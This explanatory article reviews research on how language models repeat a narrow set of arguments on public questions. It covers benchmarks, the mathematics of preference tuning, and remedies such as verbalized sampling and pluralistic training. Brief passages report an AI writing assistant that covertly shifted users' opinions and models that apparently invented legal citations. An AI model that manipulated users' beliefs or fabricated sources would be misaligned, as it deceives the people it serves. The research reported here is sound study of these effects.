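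The other reason is that the researchers kept only each model's most typical argument. If each of the five models argued from the fumes in 60 per cent of its essays and from a reason no other model uses in the rest, the fumes would be the typical argument of all five, and the unique rate would be zero. Drawing one essay at random from each model would instead give an expected rate of 42 per cent. The 3.4 per cent therefore shows that the models' most typical arguments coincide, but not that everyone who asks a chatbot gets the same answer.

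The researchers also used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to extract the arguments and identify repeats. Two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs of arguments by hand as repeats or not. The model's labels matched each researcher's 93 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the two researchers' labels matched each other.

Random mistakes at that rate would tend to shrink the gap. Suppose the judge gets 7 per cent of pairs wrong. In a group of five, a unique argument would be counted as unique only 75 per cent of the time, because the judge has to get all four comparisons right. An argument that all four others repeat would practically never be counted as unique, since the judge would have to get every comparison wrong. Random errors therefore lower the share of arguments counted as unique in a varied group far more than they raise it in a repetitive one.

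A systematic mistake could have the opposite effect. If the judge matches the polished prose of other models more readily than people's more idiosyncratic writing, it will overstate how much the models repeat one another. A hundred pairs are too few to rule this out.

### Asking one model for variety

In a second condition, Kim and colleagues asked each model to write a set of essays at once and to vary the arguments as widely as possible. This is closer to what an editor does, since the model can avoid repeating what it has already written. The arguments became more varied, though much more so for some models than for others. The unique rate ranged from 45 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 82 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The five models averaged 60 per cent, almost the same as the 62 per cent for human writers when the researchers counted every essay in each debate.

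The typical model covered only about half of the distinct main arguments that people made, from 50 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 55 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's essays were by far the most varied, but this added little coverage because many of their arguments matched none of the human writers' arguments.

A newspaper debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness shows how this happens. The table lists some of the main arguments and how many of the nine human writers and five models made each one.

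| Main argument | People (of 9) | Models asked once (of 5) | Models asked for variety (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep up basic hygiene, but stop chasing total sterility | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Better hygiene education, especially on hand washing, would save lives | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| The obsession began in the nineteenth century, and advertising sustains it | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Ideas of cleanliness differ between cultures and cause misunderstandings | 1 | 0 | 1 |
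| Trying to control everything is futile, and peace comes from accepting mess | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Religious purification is a search for the sacred | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The obsession with sterility cuts people off from one another | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| People's hygiene is dangerously inconsistent between private and public places | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All five models recommended moderation when asked once. When asked for variety, most also gave the public health and historical arguments, but the arguments about culture, mess and religion each came from only one model.

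Using several models helps. Across all the newspaper debates, the five models together covered 73.9 per cent of the human arguments. They found 98.1 per cent of those made by more than one writer but only 67.8 per cent of those made by a single writer. Adding models therefore mostly fills in what one model missed by chance, and nearly all the arguments still missing came from a single writer. Kim and colleagues found that these tended to involve specific examples, narrow proposals or an author's own way of framing the question.

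Another panel of people might not cover more than half of the human arguments either. If 65 per cent of human arguments have no match among the four or so other writers in the debate, those writers together match only 35 per cent, which is less than a single model matches when asked for variety. This comparison is unfair to people, because editors probably picked the writers to differ from one another, and a second panel chosen separately by other editors would overlap more with the first. To find out how much more, someone would have to commission two panels on the same questions.

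Some of the older debates may also have been in the models' training data, which could have helped them reproduce the human arguments. Kim and colleagues therefore looked separately at the six newest *Boston Review* forums, published between May 2025 and February 2026. All six appeared after the cutoff for Gemini's training data, but at most two appeared after the cutoff for GPT's or Claude's. The models together covered 53.8 per cent of the human arguments in these forums, compared with 63.1 per cent across all 61. Six forums are too few to say whether the training data explains the difference.

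### The reasons behind the main argument

Two writers can defend the same main argument with different supporting reasons. To compare supporting reasons, Kim and colleagues found 16 newspaper debates in which at least three people and all five models had made the same main argument. Of the people's supporting reasons, 41.0 per cent were unique, compared with 9.1 per cent of the models'. The models' share rose to 22.9 per cent when the researchers asked for variety.

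In a third condition, the researchers described a human writer to the model, including their background, tone and main argument, and asked for an essay from that person's perspective. When the same model wrote as different people, 18.4 per cent of its supporting reasons were unique. With these descriptions, the models recovered 44 to 47 per cent of the human writers' actual reasons, only slightly more than the 37 to 44 per cent they recovered without any description. Models can apparently infer little about why someone holds a view from who they are and what they want to argue.

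People's reasons were usually more specific than the models'. One writer cited Hurricane Sandy as evidence of too little investment in flood protection, and another said companies could prevent hacking with complex passwords and frequent software updates. The models tended to make general statements, such as that cybersecurity failures harm people beyond the company responsible. Such a statement is true of so many cases that it is hard to dispute, and five models can easily produce it independently.

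These percentages depend heavily on how the researchers sorted the reasons. When they counted two reasons as the same only if they were equivalent, instead of also counting strong overlap, the unique rate rose to 94.9 per cent for people and 60.6 per cent for models. The gap of about 34 points was nearly the same as before, so people's reasons varied more under either rule. But models seemed almost never to offer a distinctive reason only when strong overlap counted too.

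### Comments on proposed regulations

American federal agencies generally have to publish a proposed regulation, invite comments from anyone and consider them before making it final. These comments can be used to test language models against arguments from people no editor has picked. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) gathered 42.3 million of them from the past decade and built a test, DOCKETBench, from 558 sets of proposals on which the public had made 43,371 distinct claims. Each claim concerns a particular provision, such as that a 30-day deadline is too short for small manufacturers, so it is much narrower than the main argument of an essay.

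Each model received a proposal's provisions and wrote the claims it expected the public to make. Another language model judged which of these claims matched one a person had made. The researchers also had the models write as seven kinds of commenter, including a labour union, a law firm and a private individual, and pooled the results. In the table, validity is the share of the model's claims that a person also made, and coverage is the share of people's claims that the model also made.

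| | Claims written | Validity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 14,584 | 20.5% | 27.0% |
| with personas | 55,358 | 21.0% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 26,139 | 19.6% | 40.4% |
| with personas | 84,490 | 19.8% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5 | 29,183 | 18.1% | 37.8% |
| with personas | 92,485 | 20.3% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30,112 | 30.3% | 33.3% |
| with personas | 16,653 | 32.5% | 45.6% |

Across all models and prompts, 18 to 33 per cent of the models' claims matched a human claim. Most of the others were on a topic that commenters had raised but made a point that no commenter had made.

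Personas raised coverage considerably, but for the three GPT models this was mainly because the models wrote more than three times as many claims. Validity hardly changed, so each claim was about as likely as before to match something a person had said. Writing as a union also made a model barely more likely to match what unions in particular had said. With personas, Llama 3.3 70B wrote about half as many claims but still covered more of the human ones, so personas seem to have spread its claims more usefully.

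The models paid some attention to nearly everything. They commented on between 78 and 99 per cent of the provisions in a typical case, while people commented on 46 per cent and concentrated on a few. The kinds of claim also differed, as Spangher and colleagues found when they classified those of GPT-5 mini:

| | People | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a change to the proposal | 43.8% | 85.9% |
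| Opposes it | 30.4% | 5.1% |
| Supports it | 12.2% | 2.2% |
| Argues from procedure | 15.7% | 60.3% |
| Argues from values | 26.6% | 4.5% |
| Argues from personal experience | 5.8% | 0.8% |

The task may explain part of the first difference, since the benchmark's underlying question is how a proposed rule should change, which invites amendments more than outright rejection. The task less easily explains the shift from values to procedure. A typical procedural claim is that a provision lacks clarity, which is easy to write about almost any provision without knowing whom it affects.

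The porter's argument about the last bus is the kind that nearly disappears. A model writing as a night worker could invent a missed bus, but the town would then be weighing evidence about something that never happened. Spangher and colleagues found a similar problem with legal citations. Their models cited statutes in 1.0 per cent of claims, compared with 15.9 per cent for people. When the researchers told a model to ground its comments in law, the figure rose to 85.8 per cent, but they think many of those citations were probably invented.

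The paper concludes that models rarely make the claims that unions, campaigners and private individuals make, but its detailed analysis supports the narrower finding that models agreed with some groups less often than with others. The human points that models also raised came from each group nearly in proportion to its share of the commenters. However, when a model and a union raised the same point, the model was less likely to agree with the union than it was with a business in the same situation. Other commenters may also agree less with unions, though the researchers had too few examples to be sure.

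DOCKETBench appeared in November 2026 but tested models released in 2024 and 2025, and its breakdown by kind of claim covers only one of them. Newer models might do better, although GPT-5, the newest model tested, had the lowest validity of all when it wrote without personas. The human comments may also include some written with AI, because the researchers did not try to remove them. Any such comments would probably make the models look more like the public than they are.

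### Representing ordinary people's opinions

Many people will see one chatbot answer rather than a set of essays. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how many viewpoints a single answer represents. Its test, OvertonBench, is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable. The study used 60 questions, eight models and 1,208 participants recruited to reflect the American population.

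The researchers sorted people into groups with similar opinions on each question. Participants rated how well a model's answer represented their own view, and the score is the average share of groups that an answer represents. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 out of a possible 1, and DeepSeek V3 scored highest.

An answer that seems neutral does not necessarily represent more people. According to *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), a review of ways to evaluate language models, models that scored higher on this test tended to be less politically neutral. A bland answer about balancing health and trade may leave both the parent and the shopkeeper feeling that it hasn't stated their case.

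The score also depends on what counts as representing someone. If an answer about the street describes six opinions, including the porter's, the porter might say that it represents that opinion well or that it mostly represents other people's. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), which trains models to give answers that cover several opinions, changed the instructions for the test's automated judge so that an answer could represent a person's view by including it among others.

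A score of 0.4 is low compared with a perfect answer, but not necessarily compared with one person's answer. A neighbour giving their opinion of the street would usually represent only people who agree with them. The comparison with a perfect answer makes more sense when one chatbot replaces many neighbours. OvertonBench also measures coverage of viewpoints, so an answer could score well by giving only the most familiar argument for each side.

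*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, by Mundada, Surana and colleagues, comes closer to counting arguments. Its method, PluralEval, breaks people's responses in existing discussions into separate claims that do not overlap, then checks which of them a model's answer expresses. It needs no editor, and nobody has to decide in advance which opinions to look for. But it only tests for arguments that people posted, so it would not penalise a model for missing those that a forum's silent members never shared.

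None of these tests shows how well a second group of people would cover the first group's responses. Yang, Wenger and So (2026) make that comparison in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* for three creative tasks: listing unusual uses for an object, listing unrelated words and writing *Harry Potter* fan fiction. They split the human responses at random into two equal-sized samples and measured how much of one the other covered. The second human sample covered about 89 per cent of the first, while an equally large set of responses from a model covered 35 to 47 per cent on average, depending on the task. The gap was largest for the more unusual responses.

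These were small open models, and finding uses for a rope is different from arguing about public policy. The 89 per cent figure also comes from large samples and a fairly generous definition of a match, so a panel of five essayists would cover much less. The method could still transfer quite easily to public debate. DOCKETBench has enough comments on many proposals for researchers to split the commenters in half and measure what share of one half's claims the other half also makes.

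### Simulated deliberations

Besides making arguments, people in a debate change their minds and learn from one another. Flechtner tested whether groups of models do something similar. Each group had five participants, usually copies of the same model, which discussed a topic from a real citizens' assembly for two rounds. They answered the assembly's survey about considerations and policies before and after the discussion. The models included GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Of the 1,980 runs, which covered 12 topics, 660 were controls in which the models answered the survey twice without a discussion.

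Flechtner measured a group's diversity by how far apart its members' survey answers were. The distance between two participants is

*distance = √(sum of the squared differences between their answers)*

after putting all the answers on a common scale, and the group's diversity is the average distance across all pairs. The human assemblies started at 18.8 and fell to 17.6 as their members' answers moved closer together. The groups of models started at about 6.5, roughly a third of the human level, and rose slightly to between 6.8 and 6.9.

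The design explains much of the low starting point. Five copies of one model received the same survey with the randomness setting at zero, which makes the model always pick its most probable next word, so nearly identical answers are to be expected. The groups that combined different models are more informative, and they started at about 9.5, half the human level. The lack of convergence is also less surprising because participants who start in almost the same place have little room to move closer.

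The Deliberative Reason Index measures how consistently a group's considerations line up with its policy choices. It rose by about 0.03 in the model groups that received detailed instructions on how to deliberate, compared with about 0.10 in the human assemblies. The models gained most on a practical question about a bridge in the Australian city of Fremantle, and their scores fell on some ethical questions, such as how the Swedish city of Uppsala should treat begging. Their discussions scored about as highly as human ones on an automated measure of respect, justification and engagement. In the transcripts, however, the models mostly elaborated on one another's points and rarely defended incompatible positions.

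In a smaller experiment of 60 runs, Flechtner gave the five participants different personas he had built from clusters of real assembly members' answers. Diversity rose to 27.7, well above the human level, but the index did not improve. The participants came to agree more about the considerations but not about the policies, whereas people in the assemblies had come to agree more about both.

These groups were more divided than the assemblies partly because each cluster got one seat, whatever its size. In the assembly on energy, the five clusters had 14, 10, 2, 2 and 1 members. The three smallest therefore held three of the five seats in the simulation, though they made up 17 per cent of the real assembly. This is a reasonable way to make sure rare views are heard, but it does not reproduce the proportions of the assembly.

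The survey offers everyone the same list of considerations, so Flechtner's results do not show which arguments the models would have produced without it. They are better evidence on the narrower question of whether a group of chatbots can stand in for a group of citizens. Based on these results, organisers should not assume it can, even after making the chatbots disagree.

### Arguments that no human made

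When Kim and colleagues asked the models for variety, between 40 and 52 per cent of each model's main arguments in the newspaper debates matched nothing the human writers had said. One could see these arguments as noise or as additions to the debate.

The lack of a human counterpart is weak evidence that a model's argument is noise when the human group is this small. About 62 per cent of the human writers' own arguments had no counterpart among the other writers either, and nobody would dismiss those as noise. If one person in a hundred would make a certain argument, a random group of five would miss it 95 per cent of the time, while a group of 500 would miss it less than 1 per cent of the time. Wu and Bodhwani therefore suggest that researchers could collect repeated human responses and treat the validity of a perspective as a probability, instead of marking it present or absent.

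Some of the unmatched arguments were clearly sensible. One newspaper debate asked what the country gains and loses as Silicon Valley shapes Washington. When the researchers asked for variety, all five models argued that bringing technology workers into government was necessary to improve public services, an obvious point that none of the human writers had made. This would have added one argument to the debate, whether the researchers had asked one model or all five. All five models missed one writer's point that Silicon Valley's lack of demographic diversity gives it blind spots about the citizens it is supposed to serve.

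It is harder to argue that the models' unmatched claims in DOCKETBench add to the debate. Each set of proposals drew an average of 78 distinct human claims, so the lack of a human match is better evidence that people did not consider the point worth making. Many of the models' claims were also procedural remarks that could apply to almost any regulation. An agency that received thousands of them would have more to read without learning much about how its proposal would affect people. But some may have identified real drafting problems that the public overlooked, and the researchers did not check for this.

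Matching alone cannot distinguish these cases. A better test would mix the models' unmatched arguments with some unmatched human ones and show them to people the decision affects, without saying where each came from. Those people could judge whether each argument was relevant, was new to them and would change what they wanted to do. If the models' arguments did as well as the human ones, organisers could reasonably add them to a bot's list, but would still need to ask the night workers about the bus.

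## Why do models repeat the same arguments, and can they be made to offer more?

Language models from competing companies make the same arguments partly because developers build them in similar ways. The models learn from overlapping text, reproduce what is common in it, and then go through tuning that can make common answers even more common. Researchers have evidence for each part of this explanation but don't yet know how much each contributes.

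The repetition extends well beyond politics. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models, 25 of them in detail, on 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time or a motto for a social media page. Each model answered every request 50 times, and software scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Between answers from different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

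In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed answers from 43 of the models and found that these scores overstate the repetition. Two answers with different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief, typically score about 0.7 because they share a topic and a style. Between 20 and 32 per cent of such pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real. A river appeared in 90.2 per cent of the answers about time, but people have made that comparison since antiquity, and neither team measured how often people would make it today.

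### Overlapping text and common continuations

Developers take much of their training text from the same public sources. Jiang and colleagues suggest that different models may give similar answers because they share training data or because one was trained on another's output. They could not test this because companies keep the details of their training private. Overlapping text would also explain why models leave out the same arguments. If the town's night workers have complained about the last bus only in the staff canteen, their complaint will not be in any model's training text.

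In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict how a text continues. Suppose 60 per cent of articles in favour of closing streets cite children's health and 40 per cent cite safer cycling. A model that predicts as well as possible will give the two arguments those same probabilities, so if a thousand people each ask it for one argument, about 600 will get children's health and 400 will get safer cycling. Prediction alone therefore produces the common argument only about as often as it appears in the articles.

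The settings for choosing words can narrow the answers further. The temperature setting controls how much chance affects the choice. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100 per cent, which turns a 60/40 split between two options into 69/31. Another common setting discards unlikely words. If four continuations have probabilities of 60, 30, 7 and 3 per cent, and the system keeps only the most likely ones needed to reach 90 per cent, the last two never appear. Real models make these choices word by word, so the effect on whole arguments is less straightforward.

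### How preference tuning narrows the choice

After the first stage, developers usually tune a model on people's preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which answers they like and gives each one a score, called the reward. The developers then adjust the language model to earn more reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its original probabilities. The adjustment aims to maximise

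*average reward − β × distance from the original model*

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and β sets the size of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the standard solution. At the maximum, a small change in any answer's probability brings no further gain, which requires that

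*log(tuned probability) = log(original probability) + reward ÷ β + a constant*

Taking the exponential of both sides gives

*tuned probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward ÷ β)*

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", since one still has to rescale the results to add up to 100 per cent.

If the health and cycling arguments receive the same reward, tuning multiplies their probabilities by the same number, so the split between them stays at 60/40. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves a version of this result for any number of equally rewarded answers.

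The split changes if raters also prefer text that sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that they do, because psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before and can easily process. The reward then has two parts:

*reward = true quality + α × log(original probability)*

Here α is the strength of the preference for typical text. Putting this reward into the solution gives

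*tuned probability ∝ (original probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality ÷ β)*

Tuning now raises the original probabilities to a power. If α is four times β, the power is 5. Two equally good arguments with original probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 then get values of 0.078 and 0.010. Rescaled to add up to 1, these turn the 60/40 split into about 88/12.

Rare arguments lose proportionally far more. Suppose three equally good arguments initially appear in 50, 40 and 10 per cent of answers. At power 5, the first two appear in about 75 and 25 per cent, and the third appears about once in 4,000 answers instead of once in ten.

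To check whether raters favour typical text, *Verbalized Sampling* uses 6,874 pairs of answers that people had rated equally correct. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, and the estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on the model used to measure typicality. These estimates support the direction of the effect but not a power of 5. They use typicality per word or piece of a word, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. The typical answers may also have been clearer, which would be a good reason to prefer them.

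Tuning can narrow a model's answers even if raters don't care about typicality, because it can turn a slight majority among raters into near-unanimity in the answers. Suppose 52.5 per cent of raters prefer the health argument, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.1 in the standard model of such comparisons. If β is 0.05, tuning multiplies the odds by exp(0.1 ÷ 0.05), or 7.4, and the 60/40 split becomes 92/8.

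*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* attributes this overweighting of majority opinion to the KL penalty and proposes a version of the penalty that lets developers control variety separately. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to maximising average reward and treats the penalty as limiting that loss. The two accounts are hard to separate in the formula because the result depends on the reward divided by β, the weight on the penalty.

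The stage of tuning that reduces variety most can differ between models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two lines of models through the same three stages of tuning. One line lost most of its variety while learning to imitate example answers, before any preference tuning, and the other lost most during preference tuning. Many of the tasks were in mathematics and coding, so the pattern may differ for arguments.

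### Twenty-seven models against a web search

Wright and colleagues have made the broadest measurement of how varied models' answers are. They gave 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop. Another language model split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims, and software grouped claims with the same meaning. The researchers then calculated the effective number of claims for each topic.

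The range grew over those three years in most of the models, but not in Alibaba's Qwen family. Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5 made the largest gains over their predecessors. Tuning has evidently not made each generation narrower than the last, though the study does not explain why the range grew.

Every model still had a narrower range than a web search. GPT-5, the best of them, averaged an effective 2,621 claims per topic, while the top 40 Google results averaged 3,110, or 18.7 per cent more. The University of Copenhagen's press release *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reports GPT-5 as 18.7 per cent less varied, but by these figures it is about 16 per cent less. The researchers used a modest search, typing in only the name of each topic, and their method probably understates the range of the results.

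Few people read 40 web pages on a topic or ask a chatbot about it in 200 ways, so the comparison is more informative about the public as a whole than about any one person. Many people who each read a different page could collectively learn more than the same number who all ask the same chatbot.

Larger models produced a narrower range of claims, with estimates of about 1,130 effective claims for small models, 910 for medium ones and 720 for large ones. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more and therefore return to the same material. Small models may also make more mistakes, which would increase their measured variety because the study didn't check whether claims were true.

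Retrieval, which gives a model documents to draw on, raised the estimate from about 940 to 1,600. It helped most with general topics and with those about the United States, India, Russia, France and China. The researchers searched from the United States, and retrieval added more range for countries with more varied search results.

They also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in local languages. For five of eight countries, the models reproduced a significantly wider range of claims from the English articles, and for no country did they reproduce a significantly wider range from the local-language ones. The researchers asked their questions in English, so the results don't show how the models would answer in the local languages. But someone who asks in English about another country's history may miss interpretations familiar there.

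### Asking for several answers with probabilities

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. Zhang and colleagues ask the model for several answers with a probability for each, a method they call verbalized sampling. When asked for one joke about coffee, a tuned model tends to give the most typical one. If it is asked for five jokes with their probabilities, it still favours typical text, but a typical list of jokes is varied, so it tends to give different ones.

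*Verbalized Sampling* tests the method on poems, stories and jokes. The table gives the average variety of the results on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | One answer at a time | Five at once | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Verbalized sampling, which asks a model for several answers and the probability of each, increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, but most of the gain came from asking for five answers at once. For jokes, asking for probabilities added only 3.7 of the 32.5 points gained. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling had no consistent advantage over simply asking a model for all the answers it could give.

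Asking a model for a list of five answers, with or without probabilities, reduced their quality somewhat, especially in smaller models. Larger models avoided this loss when they reasoned first. A list also takes longer to read, and a user who wants one paragraph for a letter may copy the first answer.

The variety scores come from the same kind of similarity software that Jiang and colleagues used, so they may partly reflect differences in wording. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this with five reworded requests for metaphors, all of which raised the variety scores. One told the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery, and another told it to avoid whatever most models would write. With these two, the most common idea's share fell from 48 per cent of the answers that the researchers could classify to about 35 per cent. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0,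 which could be due to chance. Similarly, when Kim and colleagues asked models for varied essays, their arguments differed more from one another but still covered only about half of what people had argued.

Changing the request seems to help more than raising the temperature. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared book reviews by models and readers, and found that models covered more of the readers' topics when given personas than when run at a higher temperature. With personas, Gemini 2.5 covered 98 per cent of those topics. Models were much worse at reproducing the combinations of topics that make up a reader's perspective. A chatbot might similarly mention both buses and night shifts without connecting them.

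### Training a model to cover more viewpoints

Developers can also change what a model earns reward for. The training method in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, called OP-GRPO, rewards a model for covering several viewpoints in one answer. The model writes a list of viewpoints and then a summary of them. Software matches the list against a set of reference viewpoints, with each reference counting only once. The reward is roughly

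*1.5 × coverage + 0.3 × uniqueness + up to 0.2 for correct formatting*

where coverage refers to the reference viewpoints, and uniqueness is the share of the list that remains after merging near-duplicates. The model produces several answers to each question, and training makes those with above-average reward more likely.

Suppose the reference set for the street closure has ten viewpoints. A model lists five, two of which are near-duplicates, and matches four of the references. Its coverage is 0.4 and its uniqueness is 0.8, so it earns 0.6 + 0.24, plus any reward for formatting.

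On the researchers' own test, this training raised the coverage score of Qwen3-8B, a small model, to 47.2 out of 100. The untrained model scored 27.3 when explicitly asked for several viewpoints, and the much larger GPT-5.4 scored 39.2. The gain was smaller on an adapted version of OvertonBench, which the researchers had not used in training. The small model's score rose from 0.337 to 0.428 on that test, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.441 when explicitly asked for several viewpoints.

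Getting the weights right matters, as the results for another small model on questions with five reference viewpoints show.

| Weight on coverage : uniqueness | Coverage score | Uniqueness score |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for uniqueness | 53.9 | 91.4 |
| 5:1 | 54.6 | 97.7 |
| 3:1 | 48.8 | 98.5 |
| 1:1 | 43.7 | 99.0 |

The model's answers grew longer and longer without a reward for uniqueness, as it repeated itself to match more of the references. When that reward was too large, its viewpoints differed from one another but matched fewer of the references.

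A larger problem is that a language model wrote the references and people then reviewed them, so the training mostly teaches one model to cover the arguments another produced. If the porter's argument is missing from the reference set, making it does not raise a model's coverage score. Using arguments collected from people would fix this, but someone would have to collect them for thousands of questions.

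### Pooling different models

Asking several models should help if each misses different arguments. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* compared 18 open models, found that none gave the most varied answers to every question, and trained a program to choose a model for each question.

Combining arguments from several models helps less when the models miss the same ones. If five models each covered half of the human arguments and their omissions were unrelated, together they would cover 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 per cent. The five models that Kim and colleagues tested covered only about 74 per cent together, because they tended to miss the same arguments. Jiang and colleagues warn that a group of models may add little variety if their training overlaps.

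Training the models on different material might reduce the overlap. A system called Modular Pluralism trains six small models, each on text from a different community, and a larger model merges their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* reports that this system scored 0.389 on the adapted OvertonBench, lower than GPT-5.4 alone. It also has to run several models for every question, and the merged answer can omit points that only one model contributed.

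Splitting up the training data also has a drawback. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed amount of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models. The single model initially predicted new text best, because it had learned from all the data. Over ten rounds of retraining on the models' own output, four models did best on average. The study measured prediction accuracy, so it does not show that the four would have made more distinct arguments.

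### Starting from what people have said

A model does not need to generate an argument if someone gives it one. The bots built by Vuk and colleagues and by Xia and colleagues both started from people's own answers, which can supply what is missing from the training text.

Some kinds of data suit this purpose better than others. Wu and Bodhwani describe datasets such as GlobalOpinionQA, which records how opinions are distributed in different countries. A model can learn from the share of people who chose "strongly agree" how common a viewpoint is, but not why people hold it. Written answers and comments from public consultations contain reasons, though someone has to sort them, and they represent only the people who responded.

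A bot meant to raise neglected points should cover the range of arguments rather than repeat each one as often as people make it. If it matched those frequencies, an argument that 1 per cent of people make would come up in only about one answer in a hundred.

A model can also match overall frequencies while being wrong about particular groups. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups are the same size, and 80 per cent of one and 20 per cent of the other choose an option. A model that reverses these figures still gets the overall share of 50 per cent right. In the town, such a model might attribute the drivers' opinions to the cyclists and still appear accurate.

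### Why balance is different from range

Developers publish rules about how their models should handle contested questions. In the 2025 editions of its Model Spec, OpenAI encourages its models to discuss various reasonable perspectives where appropriate, giving each attention in proportion to its support. It also wants them to give the strongest arguments for a particular view when a user asks. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks for balanced information on these questions and wants Claude to be able to argue for a position in terms that its supporters would recognise.

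A model could follow these rules and still give everyone the same few arguments. Suppose a chatbot answers every question about the street with one argument for closure, the fumes, and one against, lost trade, and explains both fairly and well. Its answers are balanced, but a thousand residents who consult it will hear only two arguments between them. A chatbot that gave six arguments for closure and three against, varying them from user to user, would look less balanced but expose the town to more arguments. OpenAI's rule about support could even narrow the range of arguments, since one that only the porter makes has very little support.

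Tests of political balance have the same limitation. Anthropic's even-handedness test, for example, gives a model matching requests from opposing political positions and compares the quality of its answers. The first chatbot could do very well on this test because it does not count how many different arguments the model gives across conversations.

*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) makes a similar distinction between representing different groups and offering a wide range of valid answers. An answer can include something from every group but omit most of what each group knows. Models also give a narrow range of answers to many questions where political balance is irrelevant. When the researchers asked models ten times to prove that there are infinitely many primes, they got Euclid's proof every time, although mathematicians have published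 at least 200 proofs.

Kirsten and colleagues propose measuring range both by repeating an ordinary question many times and by explicitly asking for alternatives. Developers could run both tests on public debates and report both results. If a chatbot mentions the last bus only when asked for ten more arguments, most people in the town won't see that argument.

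## What happens to public debate when many people write with AI?

A chatbot's narrow choice of arguments affects public debate most when people publish what it writes. To find out how often newspapers do this, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues checked 186,507 articles that 1,528 American papers put online between June and September 2025 (*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, 2025). Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, flagged 9.1 per cent of the articles as wholly or partly written by AI.

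The researchers also checked 44,803 opinion pieces published since August 2022 in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Pangram flagged 0.1 per cent of those from 2022 and 3.4 per cent of those from 2025, which the researchers describe as a 25-fold rise. Between June and September 2025, it flagged 4.56 per cent of opinion pieces, compared with 0.71 per cent of news articles in the same papers.

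The percentages are more informative than the multiple. Pangram flagged 5 of the 5,029 opinion pieces (0.1 per cent) from before December 2022, when hardly anyone had access to ChatGPT, so all five may be mistakes. Some of the researchers also work for the company that makes Pangram, although a rival detector agreed with it on 88 per cent of a test sample.

About 86 per cent of the flagged opinion pieces mixed human and AI text, but the detector cannot show whether the AI corrected the grammar or supplied the argument. Regular columnists hardly used AI, and the heaviest users were politicians, executives and scientists who contributed occasionally. Guest essays are one of the main ways outside arguments reach a newspaper's readers, so the public may lose more if these essays become alike than if the columns do.

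### How suggestions change what people write

In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues reported an experiment in which people wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, and the researchers had instructed it to argue for one side. The side it argued for affected both what people wrote and what they believed afterwards, often without their noticing.

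In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) cite later work that found similar shifts on other social issues. To learn how the influence works, they analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment and interviewed 19 new participants while replaying each person's session. Because the 1,291 sessions come from the original experiment, analysing them helps explain its result but does not independently confirm it.

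People who write without help usually search their memories for experiences and reasons, then put them into words. In the interviews, participants said the assistant's suggestions interrupted that search within a second or two. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," one said. They then considered whether they agreed with the suggestion, which was easier than thinking of their own reason. Many accepted anything that did not contradict their view, then reworded it or added an example from their own lives. Even those who rejected a suggestion sometimes argued against it, so they were still writing about the subject it had raised.

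In the recorded sessions, people who had the assistant took about 31 per cent of their text from it but finished only about 7.5 per cent sooner. Reading its suggestions probably took up much of the time they saved.

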